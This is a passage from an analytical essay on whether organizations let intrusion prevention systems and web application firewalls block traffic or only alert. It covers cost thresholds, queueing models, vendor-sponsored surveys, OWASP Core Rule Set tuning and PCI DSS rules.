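- C, the cost of a wrong block;
- L, the loss from a successful attack;
- q, the chance that an attack succeeds if the IPS does not block it.

If the rule blocks, the owner pays C whenever the alarm is false, so each alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. If the rule only alerts, the owner loses L whenever the alarm is real and the attack succeeds, so the expected cost is p × q × L. Blocking is cheaper when

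p × q × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + qL)

Suppose a wrong block costs $500 in lost orders and staff time, and a successful attack costs $50,000. If every unblocked attack succeeds, q is 1 and the threshold is 500 ÷ 50,500, or about 1%, so the owner should block even if 99 out of 100 alarms are false. If only 1 unblocked attack in 100 succeeds, q is 0.01 and the threshold is 500 ÷ 1,000, or 50%.

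| Chance that an unblocked attack succeeds (q) | Block if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds | Wrong blocks worth accepting to stop one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1% | up to 100 |
| 0.1 | about 9% | up to 10 |
| 0.01 | 50% | up to 1 |

Axelsson's three hypothetical detectors, whose alarms were real about 1.4%, 12% and 58% of the time, would all be worth enforcing in the first row. Only the better two would be in the second row, and only the best in the third. So two owners with the same device and the same false alarms can reasonably choose different modes.

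The value of q is lower if the owner patches its servers promptly, the attack targets software the owner does not run, another defense stops the attack, or an analyst reads the alert in time to step in. An owner who has neglected patching has a higher q and more reason to block.

The cost of a wrong block varies just as much. A parks department loses very little if it cannot look up a tree for an afternoon. For the banks that worried about interrupting "a million dollar second", C might be $1,000,000. With L still at $50,000 and q at 1, the threshold would be about 95%. A bank would probably put L much higher, but it would still want far more certainty than Burbank before blocking a payment. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold separately for each rule and each group of servers.

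After a trial in detection-only mode, an owner can use the log to estimate p for each rule that fired and see which business activities the rule would have interrupted. The log gives much less information about q, because most entries do not show whether the attack would have worked. If a rule never fires during the trial, the owner learns almost nothing about its accuracy.

A cruder rule already existed. The patent text *Methods for cost-sensitive modeling for intrusion detection and response*, which goes back to applications filed in 2001, describes responding if the damage from an intrusion is at least as great as the cost of the response. With the figures above, $50,000 in damage against $500 for the response, this rule always favors responding. The answer may change once the owner allows for false alarms and failed attacks.

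The formula covers only events that set off an alarm, and attackers could often avoid setting one off. VandenBrink described tests in which Michael Dyrmose tried basic evasion techniques on IPSs from several major vendors. Dyrmose used the Windows flaw that the Conficker worm had exploited, which any IPS ought to recognize. Every device that caught the first disguised attack missed the second. A reader objected that at least two of the products were obsolete. Still, the result suggests that running an IPS inline gave less protection than its number of rules would imply.

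### What happens while an alarm waits

The threshold is set as if blocking and alerting were final. In practice, an analyst may later review the alarm and lift a wrong block or interrupt an attack. The harm from either choice therefore depends on how long the alarm waits for review.

Yue and Çakanyıldırım (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, modeled two linked decisions. A firm chooses how to configure its detector, which determines how many alarms it receives. It also chooses between investigating those alarms (a reactive response) and rejecting the suspicious events outright (a proactive response). Unlike in earlier, static models, the best choice can change over time as alarms pile up and analysts clear them.

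A set of slides by Yue, Çakanyıldırım and Ryu, *A Queuing Formulation of Intrusion Detection with Active and Passive Responses*, makes the role of waiting easier to see. In an active response the system cuts off every event that raises an alarm, and in a passive response it lets the event continue. Either way the alarm joins a queue for investigation. Suppose that there are N analysts, each of whom clears µ alarms a day. Each day brings B harmless events and I intrusive ones, the false-positive rate is F and the detection rate is D. The average wait, in days, is

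W = 1 ÷ (Nµ − F × B − D × I)

The bottom of the fraction is the team's spare capacity: the alarms it could clear in a day, minus the alarms that arrive.

With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, Axelsson's hypothetical installation produces about 101.4 alarms a day, of which 1.4 are real. If analysts working around the clock can clear 110 a day, an alarm waits about 2.8 hours on average. If their capacity falls by 7%, to 102 a day, the average wait rises to about 40 hours. If the detector instead raised a tenth as many false alarms and caught just as many attacks, the team with the original capacity would get to each alarm in about 15 minutes.

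In passive response, an attacker can work undisturbed for those 2.8 hours, while in active response a wrongly blocked customer stays blocked for that long. A shortage of analysts therefore makes both modes worse and does not by itself favor either.

In *Intrusion prevention in information systems*, Yue and Çakanyıldırım found that whether a firm should block first or investigate first depends not only on what it could lose from an attack or a wrong block, but also on how fast alarms accumulate and how fast staff can clear them. If its analysts are very quick, a firm with valuable data might safely investigate first, while a firm with impatient customers might block first and release anyone wrongly blocked within minutes.

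*A cost-based analysis of intrusion detection system configuration* (2010) extended the comparison with formulas for the best investigation capacity under each response. It also shows that, in its queueing model, a firm should accept a lower false-positive rate under active response than under passive, so a system that blocks should be less sensitive than one that only alerts. A company that switched to blocking without pruning its rules might well conclude that blocking does not work.

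Other researchers studied how long to wait before responding to a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the base-rate problem and derives the optimal waiting time. Because the optimal policy is often too difficult to implement, the paper also proposes a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than common alternatives such as acting after a fixed number of strikes. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) covers how to choose waiting time and sensitivity together.

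*Improving Intrusion Prevention Models* comes closest to describing what owners were doing. Its first model is a hybrid system that both detects and protects, using two thresholds. An owner could block at the higher threshold and send anything between the two to an analyst. Andre Yee's "trust index" was based on much the same idea.

These results all come from mathematics and simulation, and none of the researchers checked what firms actually did. Their models show that partial blocking can be the cheapest policy, so owners who chose it were not necessarily being timid. The models don't show whether many owners chose it by weighing costs.

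### What the surveys counted

The most detailed survey of IPS use dates from 2008. Infonetics interviewed 169 security professionals who managed IPSs, anonymously and by telephone, and asked whether they used the blocking filters fully and, if not, why. TippingPoint paid for it. The respondents' companies had 9,418 employees on average. TahawulTech gave these figures for each product:

| Product | Customers in the survey | Share using it inline |
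|---|---|---|
| TippingPoint | 38 | 91% |
| Cisco | 77 | 70% |
| IBM | 36 | 67% |
| McAfee | 26 | 67% |
| Sourcefire | 15 | about 55% |

The customers add up to 192, so some respondents must have used more than one product. The percentages are also ambiguous. TahawulTech presented them as shares of customers, but TippingPoint's press release says that respondents had placed more than 90% of their TippingPoint *devices* inline. A customer with nine devices inline and one on a mirror port would count differently under each measure.

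Customers who ran an IPS inline still set some of its rules only to alert. IBM, Cisco and McAfee customers set about half of their active filters to block and the other half to alert, while TippingPoint customers set more than 70% of theirs to block. Stiennon, who had called intrusion detection a market failure in 2003, told TahawulTech that just logging alerts was almost always pointless and that IPSs "should be doing more to block attacks".

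The sponsor's product ranked best on nearly every measure in the press release, including setup time and ease of configuration. It may have been better, but the customers may also have differed from the start. Stiennon said that TippingPoint had built its device to run inline and that Cisco had not, and Wilson agreed about Cisco. Companies that wanted to block may have bought TippingPoint, while those that wanted to watch may have bought Sourcefire, whose product came from the detector Snort. The lowest figure in the range is also uncertain because there were only 15 Sourcefire customers.

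Another Infonetics survey covered purchase decision-makers at large North American organizations that already had an IPS. CIOL reported that they had placed nearly 60% of their devices inline, and that only 15% cited false positives as a reason to keep one out of line. In TippingPoint's survey, false positives were among the top reasons, along with reliability and performance. The people who choose a product may worry less about false positives than the people who run it. Or false positives may mostly affect the later decision about which rules to let block. An owner who fears them can still put the device inline and leave the doubtful rules on alert, which would not show up in a question about placement.

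In 2013 the security training organization SANS asked more directly about blocking. SANS's *Not Your Fathers IPS* (2013) reports 439 responses, with these results:

- 11% had their IPS block automatically on all of their traffic;
- 80% used some automatic blocking;
- 28% blocked automatically only for events that they could block with great assurance.

The press release emphasized the first figure and raised the question of why organizations were not using automatic blocking more. The second figure deserves at least as much attention. If the 80% includes the 11%, as it seems to, then about 69% of respondents blocked some things automatically and not others. At most about a fifth did no automatic blocking.

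When SANS asked what respondents wanted from a next-generation IPS, 79% wanted it to recognize applications better and 67% wanted more context. SANS concluded that people needed more information before they could confidently turn blocking on. This is plausible, but Hewlett-Packard (HP), which sponsored the survey, sold IPSs and would benefit from a finding that customers want to block and need a better device to do it. HP had acquired TippingPoint along with 3Com, as Kindervag noted, so both of the main surveys on blocking were tied to the same product line.

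The sample was also self-selected, because *What's Next for IPS?* (VandenBrink, 2013) surveyed readers of a SANS security site who chose to fill in an online form. Organizations that had left their IPS in storage were unlikely to reply. The site's readers probably take more interest in their IPS than most owners do, and may be more likely to have finished tuning it.

Two later surveys measured how many organizations had an IPS, but not how many of the systems were blocking. The testing company NSS Labs surveyed 510 security professionals in the United States for a 2017 study, and 87.6% said that they deployed one. In its next study (NSS Labs, 2019), the figure was 211 out of 389, or 54%. The drop does not necessarily mean that IPS use collapsed. NSS Labs suggested that large companies were moving from equipment on their own premises to cloud services and other forms, and the two samples may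 have differed in other ways.

The surveys suggest that partial blocking was the usual arrangement and that pure detection was less common. The evidence is thin because respondents reported their own settings, and the surveys don't distinguish unfinished trials from settled choices. Still, they are evidence against the idea that most IPS owners never let the system block. Web application firewalls have separate surveys that ask different questions.

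### Who answers for an outage

*The Challenges of Using an Intrusion Detection System* (Werlinger, Hawkey and colleagues, 2008) describes one organization's attempts to get a detector working. One of the researchers spent 15 hours with two senior security specialists at a large college or university, which had bought the detector about five years earlier. The detector had crashed soon after the specialists installed it on one network, and they had no time to find out why. Other work then delayed their second attempt by several months.

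The specialists had ruled out an IPS because automatic blocking would have gone against the institution's open academic culture. The version they owned could not block anyway. They wanted to watch the most important network but could not find the spare connections. They would also have needed help from the administrators of several parts of that network, who had not been involved from the beginning and might not put security first. So the specialists chose a less critical network that carried staff traffic, and began to call the project a pilot study. They accepted that the results would be less interesting because they wanted to avoid bringing in more people.

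Agreeing on a detector had been hard even though it could not interrupt traffic, so agreeing on an IPS, which could, was presumably harder. eWeek's *IPSes Ready for Prime Time* had predicted that IPSs would "blur the line" between managing a network and managing its security. In many organizations, a network team had to keep traffic moving while a separate security team had to keep attackers out. Kindervag wrote that infrastructure and operations professionals "fear downtime" and had worried that an IPS would interrupt good traffic.

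By 2017, according to NSS Labs, security operations teams managed the IPS in 62.2% of cases, network operations teams in 21.4% and general IT teams in 9.7%. When a security team chose what to block, other people often had to restore service after a mistake, which gave them a reason to object to new blocking rules. Network teams that managed the IPS had their own reason to object, because uptime was their first concern.

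In the earlier example, with C at $500, L at $50,000 and q at 1, the cost threshold is about 1%, so blocking is worthwhile for the organization once an alarm has a 1% chance of being real. Suppose the network manager gets all of the blame for a wrong block but expects only a tenth of the blame for a successful attack, because the rest will fall on the security team or on whoever wrote the vulnerable software. The manager is in effect using an L of $5,000, which raises the threshold to about 9%. Blocking on an alarm with a 5% chance of being real is then worthwhile for the organization but not for the manager. A manager who doesn't block is responding sensibly to how the organization assigns blame, not misjudging the technology.

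Wrong blocks are also much easier to notice than prevented attacks. Network Computing's *Intrusion-Protection Systems* reported that false positives were its readers' biggest concern about these devices, and warned that inline ones would almost certainly draw user complaints. The parks department knew at once that it had lost its tree records, but when a block works, no one outside the security team has any reason to know. One practitioner told Werlinger and colleagues that with detection systems "you don't really notice any improvement", and another said that the organization's IPS "just kind of sits there".

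Thomas Ptacek, who had warned in 1998 about forged addresses, thought there was often little improvement to notice. He told Dark Reading, for its article *IPS* from about 2007, that most security teams would admit they could remove all their IPSs without suffering a major incident, but could not say the same about firewalls. He gave no figures to support this impression. If he was right, many owners faced a low q, and their caution was reasonable. But Spartaco Cicerchia, who managed network infrastructure at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, told the same publication that he ran IPSs because firewalls alone were not enough.

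Kindervag advised security teams to address the problem of visibility by showing executives the IPS's reports of all the malicious packets it had dropped, as proof that the teams' work was effective. He also argued that an IPS protects uptime, since attacks can bring down critical systems too. That gives network teams their own reason to support blocking. The reports are less convincing. TippingPoint said that its devices blocked more than 235,000 attacks a month for the average customer, but this figure counts attempts, many of which would have failed against a patched server or were aimed at software the customer did not have.

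Speed was a separate worry, since an overloaded inline device can delay everybody's traffic. Buyers could not rely on the advertised capacity because, as Scarfone and Mell explained, real capacity also depends on the mix of protocols, the depth of inspection, how long connections last and how many are open at once. Pescatore said that clients did not turn everything on partly because of performance and partly because they risked blocking legitimate traffic, and that the industry still had to solve the performance problem.

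Delay can explain why an owner would keep a device out of the traffic path or switch off rules that take a lot of processing. It explains less well why an owner would leave a rule on alert once the device is inline, because the device inspects the traffic either way. The fear of blocking legitimate traffic and the time needed to check each rule seem more important in that decision.

One practitioner told Werlinger and colleagues that with intrusion prevention the organization could install software patches quarterly and no longer have to "run around" every month. Quarterly patching would make blocking more valuable, but it would also leave the servers more exposed whenever a rule failed. Six of the nine interviewees who discussed intrusion detection worked in academic organizations, as did the two specialists, so the study may overstate how much an open culture discourages blocking, and a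 bank would have other reasons to hesitate.

Not all academic networks rejected blocking. Basgen (2007), who worked in information security at Pima Community College in Arizona, recommended TippingPoint on a mailing list for security staff in higher education. The college had used it for about three years and found that its filters responded quickly to new worms and attacks. "Our networking department loves the device," he wrote. He did not say how many of the filters were set to block.

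## Web application firewalls, 2002 to 2025: trial periods that did not end

A network IPS mostly protects software that thousands of organizations run, so if a signature for Microsoft's database server produces false positives, the vendor can correct it once for every customer. A WAF often protects an application that only one organization runs, and no vendor can know in advance what legitimate input to it looks like. For example, a programmers' forum has to accept text that a bank's transfer form should never receive.

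The rules that come with a WAF are therefore generic. One of the most widely used sets is the free Core Rule Set (CRS), a project of the web security foundation OWASP. According to the CRS manual page *False Positives and Tuning*, a new installation has no information about the applications behind it. The set includes ready-made exceptions for popular programs such as WordPress, but the owner of a custom application has to write their own.

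Ordinary language causes many of the false positives. Shadow4040's *Rule 942360 false-positive on Keyword alter* (2018) reports that a rule against SQL injection matched a person's birth name, Alter, which is also a database command. The same rule matched the phrase "live update chart", according to Lightrun's *Many false positives with 942360*. Lightrun's *Rule 942200 triggers a substantial number of false positives* reports that another rule blocked the text "yes, bob's", and that running its pattern over a million Wikipedia sentences produced 28,342 matches, or about 2.8%. If visitors' comments resembled those sentences, and each sentence carried the same independent risk, a ten-sentence comment would set off the rule about a quarter of the time.

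Some products check word order as well as words. The filter in Vercara's *SQL Grammar* would pass "3 drop leaf table in stock" and reject "drop table leaf", which has the order of a database command. Checking order avoids some easy mistakes, but it doesn't help the programmers' forum, where people post working commands.

Applications also change, so a rule that caused no trouble last month may start blocking legitimate customers when a new release adds a field for formatted text. In a survey by the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group (ESG), respondents supported an average of 195 internally developed applications, up from 139 two years earlier (Grady and DeMattia, 2021, *Reaching the Tipping Point of Web Application and API Security*).

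### How the Core Rule Set reaches a decision

ModSecurity, first released in 2002, is the engine that most often runs these rules. In *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018), Betarte, Giménez and colleagues wrote that owners normally use ModSecurity's detection-only mode for a "learning phase", and that the WAF is really useful only when it blocks.

The early Core Rules did not block by default. In an example from the security company LevelBlue, they identified a SQL injection attempt, logged it and let it through. Owners who wanted to block could set the rules so that any single match blocked a request. This was fast, but according to LevelBlue's *Advanced Topic of the Week Traditional vs. Anomaly Scoring Detection Modes*, when a rule misfired, the owner typically copied it into a local file, edited the copy and disabled the original. Owners who had done this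 many times then failed to update their rules when new versions came out.

The project's answer was to separate detection from the decision to block. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains the method:

1. Rules inspect the request. A match blocks nothing by itself but adds points to the request's score: 5 for a rule of CRITICAL severity, 4 for ERROR, 3 for WARNING and 2 for NOTICE.
2. The engine compares the total with a threshold, which is 5 by default. If the score is 5 or more, it refuses the request.
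3. If the request passes, the application handles it, and more rules inspect the response. Here the default threshold is 4. The engine can withhold the page from the visitor, but the application has already acted on the request.

At the default threshold, one CRITICAL match is enough to block. Adding up scores matters mainly for minor irregularities, which are harmless alone but more suspicious together.

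Owners can raise the threshold to get fewer wrong blocks. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so real attacks of that kind often score 15, 20 or more, and a threshold of 10 would still stop most of them. But a rare attack that only one rule covers will never score more than 5, so it would get through. The project therefore advises owners to raise the threshold only while they are tuning. The content delivery company Cloudflare offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60, with 40 as the default. At 5 points a match, a request would have to set off eight CRITICAL rules to reach 40. According to the project's manual, this is not a proper implementation and will let attacks through. Cloudflare has an obvious reason for caution, since it offers the same rules to many sites that nobody has tuned them for.

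### Scoring one harmless comment

LevelBlue published a log entry, from an older version of the rules, for a message board comment containing the phrase "select a new user". Rule 959514 looks for the word "select" followed within 40 characters by the word "user", a combination that also occurs in commands for stealing account records. The entry contains the rule's number, its severity (CRITICAL), the page (/message_board.php) and the field (comment).

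Suppose also that the visitor's browser leaves out something minor that a NOTICE rule checks for. With today's default scores, the request gets

5 (CRITICAL) + 2 (NOTICE) = 7

which is above the threshold of 5, so the visitor sees an error page. The SQL rule would have been enough without the other match. In detection-only mode, the comment appears on the board and the log has two more entries.

To let such comments through, the owner can write an exception like this one:

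```
SecRule REQUEST_URI "@beginsWith /message_board.php" \
    "id:10050,phase:1,pass,t:none,nolog,\
    ctl:ruleRemoveTargetById=959514;ARGS:comment"
```

The first line limits the exception to requests for the message board. The last line makes the engine skip the comment field when it applies rule 959514 to those requests. All other checks still run, so the visitor's score falls to 2 and the comment passes. The owner must place the exception before the Core Rule Set, because the engine cannot exclude a field from a rule it has already applied.

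### What each exception gives away

The owner could have solved the problem in several other ways, some of them much quicker to write:

| Change | Protection lost |
|---|---|
| Raise the threshold from 5 to 10 | Any attack that sets off only one CRITICAL rule can pass, on every page |
| Turn off all SQL injection rules everywhere | The WAF no longer looks for SQL injection |
| Turn off all SQL injection rules on the message board | An attacker can inject commands through any field on that page |
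| Turn off rule 959514 everywhere | Attacks that only this rule catches can pass, on every page |
| Exempt the comment field from rule 959514 on every page | The same attacks can pass, but only through fields with that name |
| Exempt the comment field from rule 959514 on the message board | The same attacks can pass, but only through one field on one page |

A broad exception is sometimes safe, such as turning off the SQL rules when nothing behind the WAF uses an SQL database. For the message board, the last option is clearly best, but it still carries some risk. The comment field accepts free text from strangers and probably stores it in a database, so it is one of the likelier places for an attack, as fields that cause false positives often are. Because the SQL rules overlap, an injection that slips past one may still set off several others. A narrow exception to the only rule against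 some rarer attack would leave that field with no protection against it.

Exceptions to the data format checks can be worse. If an owner permits a new content type without configuring the engine to parse it, attackers may be able to bypass the WAF completely.

False positives also cause problems if nobody writes an exception, even in detection-only mode. Analysts start to ignore alerts, and the log may record what the visitor typed. In the project's example, a user's password is "/bin/bash", the name of a system program, and the WAF writes it to the error log in plain text each time the user logs in.

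Some owners would rather protect one weak spot than tune a whole site. An operator writing in OWASP CRS's *Running CRS rules only on certain parameters* (2017) wanted to block SQL injection on a single page and let users type freely everywhere else. This amounts to a virtual patch, a blocking rule that shields a known flaw until somebody fixes the software. The operator was certain the site had no other SQL injection flaw, but few owners can be that sure, and the Core Rule Set is meant for whole sites.

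The choice of field also matters to rule writers. In OWASP CRS's *False negatives false positives* (2025), a project member responded to a report of missed attacks by trying a rule that refuses any request whose User-Agent header contains "select" and later "where". Browsers use that header to identify themselves, so it should seldom contain English sentences. The same pattern applied to a comment field would block anyone who wrote "select the shop where you bought it".

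### More rules, more tuning

Owners choose how many rules to run by setting a paranoia level from 1 to 4. Each level includes the rules of the levels below it. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes level 1 as a baseline for everybody with a web server, and suggests level 2 for sites that hold real user data, such as online shops. Level 3 is for online banking and level 4 for an organization's "crown jewels". Tuning away the false positives at level 4 could take many weeks, according to the page.

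In *ModSec-Learn* (2024), Scano, Floris and colleagues measured the trade-off for SQL injection. They ran version 4.0.0 of the rules, without exceptions, on 5,000 harmless samples and 5,000 attacks. At each level they tried every possible threshold and noted how many attacks the rules caught when 1% of the harmless samples were flagged.

| Paranoia level | SQL injection rules active | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
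|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.50% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.45% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.55% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.55% |

The firewall caught fewer attacks with more rules enabled. At the higher levels, harmless text triggers more rules and scores more points, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%, and many attacks then score below it. Without tuning, a stricter setting can therefore protect a site less. An owner who writes exceptions instead of raising the threshold should do better than these figures.

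A false-positive rate of 1% is also much too high for most sites. A shop that handles 100,000 harmless requests a day would refuse 1,000 of them. Researchers often use 1% as a point of comparison, but it is little help to a shop owner deciding which level is safe to enforce. Betarte and colleagues cited rates from earlier work that were close to 40% in some cases, and noted that so many false positives would in effect be a denial of service.

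Scano and colleagues also trained machine-learning models to choose the points for each rule. The best model caught 99.45% of attacks at levels 3 and 4, at the same 1% false positive rate. A simpler model caught 99.35% at level 4 while giving 18 rules no weight, which suggests that those rules were unnecessary for the task. Such a model can also give a rule a negative weight if a match points more to legitimate traffic than to an attack. The paper describes the method as adapting the rules to the application they protect. However, the results don't show how well a model would work on one shop's new release, because the harmless samples came from a mixture of real sites and the researchers split the data at random between training and testing.

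An owner can also set the engine to block on level 1 while it logs what the level 2 rules would have added to the score. The owner writes exceptions for the level 2 rules and then raises the blocking level. Until then, the owner is blocking on level 1 with level 2 still on trial, much like the IPS owners who enforced a few signatures and left the rest on alert.

O'Reilly's *How to tune your WAF installation to reduce false positives* calls the work "a tedious process". The Swiss security company netnea says in its tutorial, *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, that a new installation can produce thousands of false alarms at the higher levels. Sorting them requires knowledge of both the rules and what the application should accept, and often no one person has both. In ESG's survey, 32% of respondents said that IT operations had primary responsibility for securing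 web applications, 21% named developers or DevOps teams, and 18% named the security team.

### How a trial is supposed to end

The OWASP CRS project advises owners who are moving from version 3 to version 4 of its rules to spend one to two weeks in detection mode, or at least two weeks if they discard their old exceptions and start again. The project's *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 part 6 tuning* (2026) tells owners to list the rules that fired, work out whether each match was an attack or a legitimate request, and write narrow exceptions for the legitimate ones. They then switch to blocking and keep detailed logs for the first week.

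Two weeks of traffic may not include everything the application does. A form that accountants use once a year will not appear in the log, so somebody has to test it by hand. Some false positives also appear only after others are fixed. With an optional setting called early blocking, the engine can refuse a request after checking only its headers. If that refusal was a false positive, fixing it lets the engine check the body, which may set off other rules.

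An upgrade can put a WAF that has blocked for years back into a trial period. CRS 4 moved many rules to higher paranoia levels, according to OWASP CRS's *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 part 4 scoring* (2026). Sites at level 1 should therefore get fewer false positives, but they may miss some attacks they used to catch. Owners also have to check whether their old exceptions still refer to the right rules. The safest way to upgrade is to send a copy of the traffic to a second WAF with the new rules while the old one keeps blocking. Alternatively, a plugin can run both versions in one engine. An owner who can do neither may have to replace the old rules and go back to detection-only mode for a week or two.

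The owner of a new WAF can turn blocking on from the start but set the threshold so high that no request will ever reach it. The configuration in netnea's *Including OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* uses 10,000, which would take 2,000 CRITICAL matches. The owner then lowers the threshold in stages, fixing the false positives with the highest scores first, which divides the work into smaller jobs. If the owner stops at 1,000, the WAF's mode is hard to describe, because blocking is turned on but no requests are blocked.

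A single page can end up in the same state. In a forum post, *ModSecurity + CRS 4.19.0 blocking JSON POST*, a user described an API that rejected requests because an ordinary text field began with "Make" and a profile picture's URL contained ".profile". The user tried narrow exceptions and, as a last resort, removed rule 949110 for that API. Rule 949110 compares the score with the threshold, so without it the other rules still add points but cannot block the request.

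### What the surveys counted

Three vendors paid for surveys that people often quote as evidence that most WAFs don't block. The surveys used different questions, and none produced a reliable count.

The oldest survey is Ponemon Institute's *Efficacy of Emerging Network Security Technologies* (2013), sponsored by the network equipment maker Juniper. It reports 4,774 respondents in nine countries and a response rate of 3.4%, although subtracting the rejected and screened-out surveys from the total leaves 4,543. Only people who said their organization used a WAF, or planned to within a year, answered the questions about WAFs. There were 1,907 of them before the final screening. Of those who answered, 42% said their organization deployed its WAF in block mode, 53% said it did not and 5% were unsure. Some of the 53% may not have had a WAF yet.

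Those who did not block could give more than one reason:

- 60% said that false positives sometimes blocked real customers;
- 54% found blocking rules too difficult to set and update;
- 48% had too little time to interpret and deal with blocked traffic;
- 36% lacked expert staff to interpret it.

Ponemon concluded that concern about false positives affected a majority of the installed base of WAFs and newer firewalls. For WAFs, the share appears to be smaller, at about 32% of those who answered (60% of 53%). When Ponemon asked the whole sample about nine network security priorities, fewer people gave high priority to reducing false positives than to any of the others. The other three reasons are mostly about staff and time, problems that better rules would only partly solve.

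Ponemon also asked the organizations that did block how long they had waited after setting up the WAF. Of these, 51% had turned blocking on within a few days and another 23% within a few weeks. Only 11% had taken longer than a few months. This fits the Core Rule Set project's advice of a week or two, and it suggests that a WAF still in detection-only mode after a year is not in a normal trial. But the figures leave out organizations that were still waiting, so they make trials look shorter. Ponemon did not ask the 53% that were not blocking how long they had run that way or whether they planned to start.

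The second survey, Ponemon's 2019 *The State of Web Application Firewalls*, covered 595 people responsible for deploying a WAF. Its sponsor, Cequence Security, sold an alternative to conventional WAFs. Ponemon wrote in the summary that 22% of respondents' WAFs "both detect and block attacks", under a heading stating that most WAFs only detect them.

The press account, *Web Application Firewalls Aren’t Doing the Job, Survey Finds* (Schwartz, 2019), gives different numbers. It reports that 43% of organizations used WAFs to generate alerts, 35% for "detection and blocking" and 22% for both. These add up to 100%, so they look like answers to one question, but "both" makes no sense if the middle group already did both. Perhaps the middle answer was blocking alone, in which case 57% of WAFs blocked something and the heading about most WAFs was wrong. If Schwartz described the answers correctly,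 the meaning of the 22% is unclear, and the figure should not be quoted without that caveat. The two accounts also disagree about attacks that got past the WAF. Ponemon reported that 65% of respondents experienced them frequently or sometimes, while Schwartz reported 86%, which may include people who said they happened rarely.

The survey's figures on workload are clearer. On average, staff spent 45 hours a week responding to WAF alerts and 16 hours creating and updating rules, or about one and a half full-time jobs. VandenBrink's estimate for a simple IPS was four to eight days a month, so these WAFs took roughly four to eight times as much work, though they also protected an average of 158 applications, which a simple IPS would not. Organizations paid $419,100 for WAF products and services and another $200,500 for staff. Larry Ponemon, who founded the institute, told Schwartz that owners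 deal with false positives by adding exceptions, and that this in some ways defeats the purpose of a WAF. His criticism is fair when an owner turns off whole groups of rules, but too harsh when the exception is narrow.

### How 91% of organizations became 91% of WAFs

The third survey produced the most striking number. ESG questioned 500 people in March 2021 for Fastly, which sells a WAF. Grady and DeMattia asked what their organizations had done in the last 12 months because of false positives from web application and API security tools. (An API is an interface through which programs exchange data.) The answers were:

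- 53% had configured tools to log or monitor instead of blocking;
- 12% had turned tools off;
- 26% had done both;
- 9% had done neither.

The first three add up to 91%. Fastly's *Blocking Advanced Web Attacks with a Next-Gen WAF*, a promotional page that still contained placeholder text, turned this into a claim that 91% "run in log or monitor mode only" or shut their WAF off completely.

The 91% in ESG's survey counts organizations that had switched at least one tool to monitoring mode or turned one off. It includes any organization that moved one tool to monitoring for a week, tuned it and switched it back, as well as any that turned everything off for good. Respondents used an average of 11 tools, including WAFs and defenses against bots and floods of traffic. If each of the 455 organizations in the 91% had changed just one tool, they would have changed 455 out of about 5,500, or 8%.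 The real share could be much higher, but the survey gives no way to work it out. It also doesn't show how many tools were still in monitoring mode when people answered.

Grady and DeMattia also wrote that 82% of the survey's respondents had turned off tools less than a month after deploying them. Since only 38% had turned any off in the past year, the 82% must refer to a smaller group. They reported that 92% would prefer blocking if they could dramatically reduce false positives, but only 232 people answered that question, and 60% chose "probably". Few respondents worked in security, and most managed IT or software development.

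The survey is still useful evidence that false positives drive owners away from blocking, at least for a time. Respondents estimated that they received 53 alerts a day and that 45% were false. The share reporting average downtime of a few days or more was 46% for attacks and 46% for false positives. And 68% said that their organization wrote new rules at least once a month, with testing that typically took at least a week. On these figures, many organizations are testing a rule at least a quarter of the time. If 55% of alerts are real, blocking on the average alert would cost less than letting the traffic through, at the illustrative costs used earlier for IPSs, even if only 1 in 100 unblocked attacks succeeded. But a few rules misfire constantly, which the average doesn't show, and an owner has to find them before enforcing the rest.

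No later survey gives a sound figure for the share of WAFs that block. ESG questioned 383 security and IT professionals in the United States and Canada in November 2024, again for Fastly. Fastly's press release, *New Research Reveals Critical Gaps in Web App and API Security*, reports that 92% of organizations had at least one WAF and 67% relied on several from different vendors, but gives no share in blocking mode. A yes-or-no question about blocking would not mean much for an organization with several WAFs. Vendors report that a high share of their own customers use blocking mode, but those customers are not typical of all WAF owners.

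### Alerts in place of blocking under the payment-card rules

Many organizations have a WAF because they accept payment cards. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organizations that store, process or transmit card data. Its old requirement 6.6 let them either have their public web applications reviewed for flaws or put an automated tool, such as a WAF, in front of those applications. Version 4 kept that choice until March 31, 2025, when requirement 6.4.2 made the automated tool mandatory.

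The PCI standard has not made blocking mandatory. Under version 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.4.2*, the tool must be in front of the application, running, up to date and producing audit logs. It must also either block attacks or raise an alert "that is immediately investigated". The earlier rule, which let organizations choose between a review and a tool, also allowed alerts instead of blocking. The 2025 deadline therefore forced some organizations to install a WAF, but did not force any to turn on blocking. Version 4.0.1 was still current in June 2026, when the council opened a comment period, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

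Suppliers sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. The security vendor Fortra says in a guide that the standard mandates a tool that "doesn't merely detect threats but actively prevents them". AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* lists rules in blocking mode as evidence of compliance. Blocking does satisfy the requirement, but a merchant who reads only these documents would not learn about the alternative.

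Some of the confusion comes from the standard's wording. The requirement begins by calling for a tool that "detects and prevents" attacks. Organizations may also meet a requirement by their own method if it achieves a stated objective. According to netnea's *WAF Operations for PCI Companies*, the objective here is that applications must be protected "in real time". An alert cannot provide real-time protection against SQL injection that succeeds with one request, although it may let an analyst stop what the attacker does next.

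Investigating every alert immediately, as the alternative requires, is also more work than blocking, so an owner who chose detection-only mode to save work would have to do more of it to comply. Attacks arrive at all hours, but the organizations in Ponemon's 2019 survey typically had 2.5 full-time employees to manage the WAF. That is about 100 hours of work for a 168-hour week, and those employees also had to write rules. Most of the organizations would need an outside monitoring service or staff on call at night. No survey shows how many merchants rely on alerts, how quickly they investigate them, or how often assessors check.

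## 2010 to 2025: attacks that were seen but not stopped, and protections that caused outages

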